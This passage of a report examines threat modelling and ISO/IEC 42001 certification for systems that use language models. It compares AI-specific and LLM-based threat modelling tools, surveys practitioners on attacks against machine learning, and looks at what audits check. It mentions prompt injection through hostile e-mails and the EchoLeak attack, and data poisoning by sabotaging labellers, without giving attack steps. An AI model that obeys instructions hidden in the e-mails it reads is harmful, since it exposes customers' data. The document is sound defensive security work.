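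### Do methods made for AI do better?

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, 2026) applied three threat modelling methods made for AI to a small firm's system, in which language models read customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and write market reports for the customers. The researchers compared the threats each method produced with nine of the ten categories in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, leaving out the tenth because it did not apply.

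| OWASP category | AIaaS Framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage, misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

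The methods did best on attacks against a model's data and inputs, and worst on matters outside the model, such as where it came from, what it is allowed to do and who relies on its answers. The retailer could therefore find the hostile e-mail but miss that the refund tool can also change bank details.

The study covered a single system, and the researchers decided which threats matched which category. An OWASP category describes a type of weakness that a system may or may not have, so a method that missed a category did not necessarily miss a flaw in this firm's system.

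Seven of the firm's developers read the results and rated the three methods. They gave the highest scores to ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. This is some evidence that developers learn from threat modelling, although these developers had not used the methods themselves.

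Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, avoided having to decide what counts as a missed threat by using two applications that programmers had deliberately built with a total of 70 known flaws. Ten of the flaws were in a fictional bank's AI customer support, which is fairly similar to the retailer's assistant. The researchers gave two tools the system diagrams and descriptions but not the list of flaws. An expert then checked whether each flaw matched a threat that the tool had listed.

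Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE, found 39 of the 60 conventional flaws (65%) and none of the ten in the AI customer support. So a conventional analysis finds real problems, but a firm that relied on this tool for an AI system could miss flaws in the AI components.

### Threat models written by language models

The other tool in that experiment was ThreMoLIA, which the researchers developed themselves. It uses OpenAI's GPT-5 together with catalogues of attacks, including some specific to AI. At its best, it covered 65 of the 70 flaws, including all ten in the AI customer support.

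That comparison probably makes ThreMoLIA look better than it is. Adamov and colleagues chose its best configuration, which for the bank combined the output of two runs with different prompts, whereas Microsoft's tool ran once. They also did not penalise irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed every attack in every catalogue could have scored close to 100%. They reasonably argue that a threat without a matching flaw may still be valid, but somebody at the retailer would have to read all of them. The applications might also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the researchers changed the names to limit any effect.

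Language models did much worse in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used six tools to generate 56 threat models for two applications with biometric login, and compared these with threat models by novices and experts. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, particularly at finding the threats that experts had listed. Prompt wording affected the results about as much as the models' reasoning ability did.

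The two results are compatible because one experiment tested whether a tool's list covered known flaws, and the other whether it resembled what people had written. An expert's list can also include subtle threats that a practice application, built to teach common mistakes, does not contain.

Some of the low scores may also come from the measurement, because Mollaeefar and colleagues used software to match threats by the similarity of their wording. *ThreatForest* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with such matching. It describes AI agents that read a program's source code, build attack trees and use a model that compares meanings to link each attack step to a technique in a public catalogue. A panel of language models, with human experts to settle doubtful cases, judged only 29% of those links defensible. The matching tasks differ, so the figure doesn't carry over directly. But the retailer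 should check any ATLAS or ATT&CK technique that an AI tool attaches to a threat, because the reference may well be wrong even if it looks precise.

Other studies provide less evidence than they seem to that AI can find threats. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, tested how well eight language models sorted threats to 5G networks into STRIDE categories. Larger models usually did better, but not consistently or well enough for "reliable threat modelling". The threats were already written down, so the test didn't measure whether the models could find them, and missing a threat matters much more than misclassifying it. In *Auspex* (2025), eight experts mostly approved of AI-written threat models. Reviewers can spot a wrong entry much more easily than a missing one, so their approval is weak evidence that the threat models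 were complete.

Models have also improved since these experiments, so the poor results may no longer hold. For now, the retailer could sensibly have its own team write a list first, because people who start from a fluent, plausible list may stop looking for anything else. It could then run a language model several times and compare the lists. In the experiment with the fictional bank, two runs together covered 58 of 63 flaws, while the better run alone covered 54.

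### What practitioners report

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. They asked respondents whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems or workflows, which security problems worried them, and how relevant they considered particular attacks.

Only 24 respondents (17.3%) had experienced a circumvention, and five of them (3.6% of the sample) described an attack on machine learning. Of the other 19, nine gave too little detail to classify, six described data breaches and four described ordinary attacks, such as criminals using a firm's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

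Even the five are not all clear cases. Three concerned evasion, but two of those were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The other two concerned poisoning. In one, workers at a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the work. This case makes the retailer's threat of a dishonest employee who mislabels fraud cases more plausible.

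The researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. Respondents also couldn't report attacks they hadn't noticed, and many may not have known what to look for. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites earlier interviews at 28 organisations, where most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems.

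The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the widespread use of assistants that read e-mail and call tools. The incident data behind OWASP's 2026 list is more recent, but it mainly covers flaws in products, so it can't be used to update the survey's 3.6% figure.

### Do researchers assume too much access?

Many respondents who considered an attack irrelevant to their firm said that nobody had the access needed to carry it out. For poisoning, the most common reason was that outsiders could not reach the training data (14 replies). For evasion, it was that attackers could not reach the deployed model's input data (11 replies). One respondent's company used podcasts stored with several distributors, so an attacker would have had to alter the audio at more than one of them.

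These replies support a wider criticism of research on attacks. An experiment may give the attacker a model's weights, or let them change any value in its input, because that makes the weakness easier to study. A firm that copies such attacks into its threat model may spend money on defences against attackers who do not exist.

Attackers' access to a system can grow without anyone deciding that it should. When a firm replaces its own model with a published one, anyone can download the weights and practise attacks on them. When it connects a model to a mailbox, anyone with an e-mail account can write part of the prompt, and the EchoLeak attack required no more access than that. The developers in the study by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues took prompt injection seriously because their system reads text from outside the firm and holds sensitive customer data.

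Some respondents also dismissed attacks they had misunderstood. Five of the replies that called evasion irrelevant discussed the training data, which evasion does not change. Grosse and colleagues found that people who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them. Knowing less may partly explain why the others were less worried, though specialists can overrate the dangers they study.

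The criticism is fair for only some parts of a system. At the retailer, few people can change a fraud label, but anyone can send the assistant an e-mail. The threat model's column for what the attacker needs shows this difference, and the retailer should check it again whenever it connects a system to something new. The retailer should also count insiders as possible attackers, since the people who sabotaged the labels had access to them as labellers.

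### What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

A firm that wants a certificate hires an outside body to audit its AI management system. The audit has two stages, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* explains. In the first, which usually takes one or two days, the auditor reviews the system's design, including its policies and documents. In the second, the auditor interviews staff, observes processes and collects evidence that the firm does what its documents describe.

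Auditors work from samples. According to the consultancy Elevate Consult, they pay more attention to high-risk AI systems and may ask for the review records of a model released in the previous quarter. At the retailer, an auditor might choose the refund attack and follow it from the threat model to the test results, the treatment plan and the director's signature. The auditor could still miss another threat that has no records.

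ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certification bodies, adding to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The edition that ISO/IEC (2025) published in July 2025 covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical competence, the use of outside experts, how long an audit should take, and checks after certification. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the competence criteria to the market being new. Competence matters because an auditor who has never heard of prompt injection won't ask why a threat model leaves it out.

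In the final draft, ISO/IEC (2025) based audit time partly on how many people work on the organisation's AI, with factors for adjusting the result. The retailer has only a few such people, but its assistant serves thousands of customers. If the adjustments did not allow for that, the audit could be too short given the harm the system could do.

#### Does the auditor test a model?

None of the headings in ISO/IEC 42006 mentions testing an AI model. Elevate Consult includes "technical assessments of AI systems and controls" in the second stage, which could mean anything from reading a test report to running an attack. BSI (2025) sells certification and offers a technical assessment of AI products as a separate service. Unless the certification body confirms otherwise, a customer should assume that the auditor looked at the firm's test records and did not attack the model.

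Suppose the company that supplies the retailer's hosted model has a certificate. It would answer some of the retailer's questions much better than others.

| What the retailer wants to know | How far the certificate helps | What else to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the supplier have a process for assessing and treating AI risks? | A good deal | Date of the last audit |
| Does that process cover the model we rent? | Only if the certified scope includes it | Wording of the scope |
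| Did the supplier's analysts miss an important threat? | Very little | List of threats, catalogue and version used, and who took part |
| How often does the model obey hidden instructions? | Not at all | Success rates, with the model version and the number and type of attempts |

### Can a thin threat model pass?

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers a process, which a firm can follow without much thought. Clause 6.1.2 specifies no method, so the retailer could copy the three example threats from Annex B, rate each one "low", have a manager sign the page and repeat the exercise every year. The results would be consistent and easy to compare but would omit the hostile e-mail.

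The clause also requires results to be "valid", and a good auditor could object that such results are not. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* that a useful description identifies the design flaw, proposes a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the particular system. "Data poisoning: low" does none of these. However, the standard does not define "valid", so the firm could dispute the finding. Missing entries are also far harder for an auditor to recognise than badly written ones.

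Defenders of the standard can reply that finding threats is only part of the job. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding ISO 42001 Responsible AI Governance in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* emphasises that firms must keep reviewing and correcting their work as data, models and uses change. An analysis is also useful only if people read it and act on it, and the low repair rates that Cobalt reports for AI suggest that many firms already know about more flaws than they fix. A management system requires the firm to repeat the analysis and name someone to act on it. The developers surveyed by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wanted much the same: clear ownership, templates, and threats that appear in the system they already use to track their work.

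This is a good reason to have a process, but it doesn't address the complaint about thin threat models. A named owner can act only on the listed threats, and repeating a poor analysis may just repeat its omissions.

The retailer can close much of the gap by writing stricter rules for itself. Its procedure could require the team to check every threat model against the current version of a named catalogue, include at least one person who did not work on the previous threat model, and test every high-priority threat. These would then be the retailer's own requirements, so breaking one would be a nonconformity under clause 10.2. An auditor who knew little about prompt injection could still check whether the retailer had followed them.

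None of the studies described here compares certified firms with uncertified ones, so they do not show whether certified firms suffer fewer successful attacks. A simple comparison could mislead, because firms that already manage security well may be more likely to seek a certificate. They may also detect and report more incidents, which would make them look worse. A fairer study would run the same attacks against similar systems at both kinds of firm, before and after certification, and record how many of the exposed flaws each firm had already listed in its threat model and how many it later fixed.
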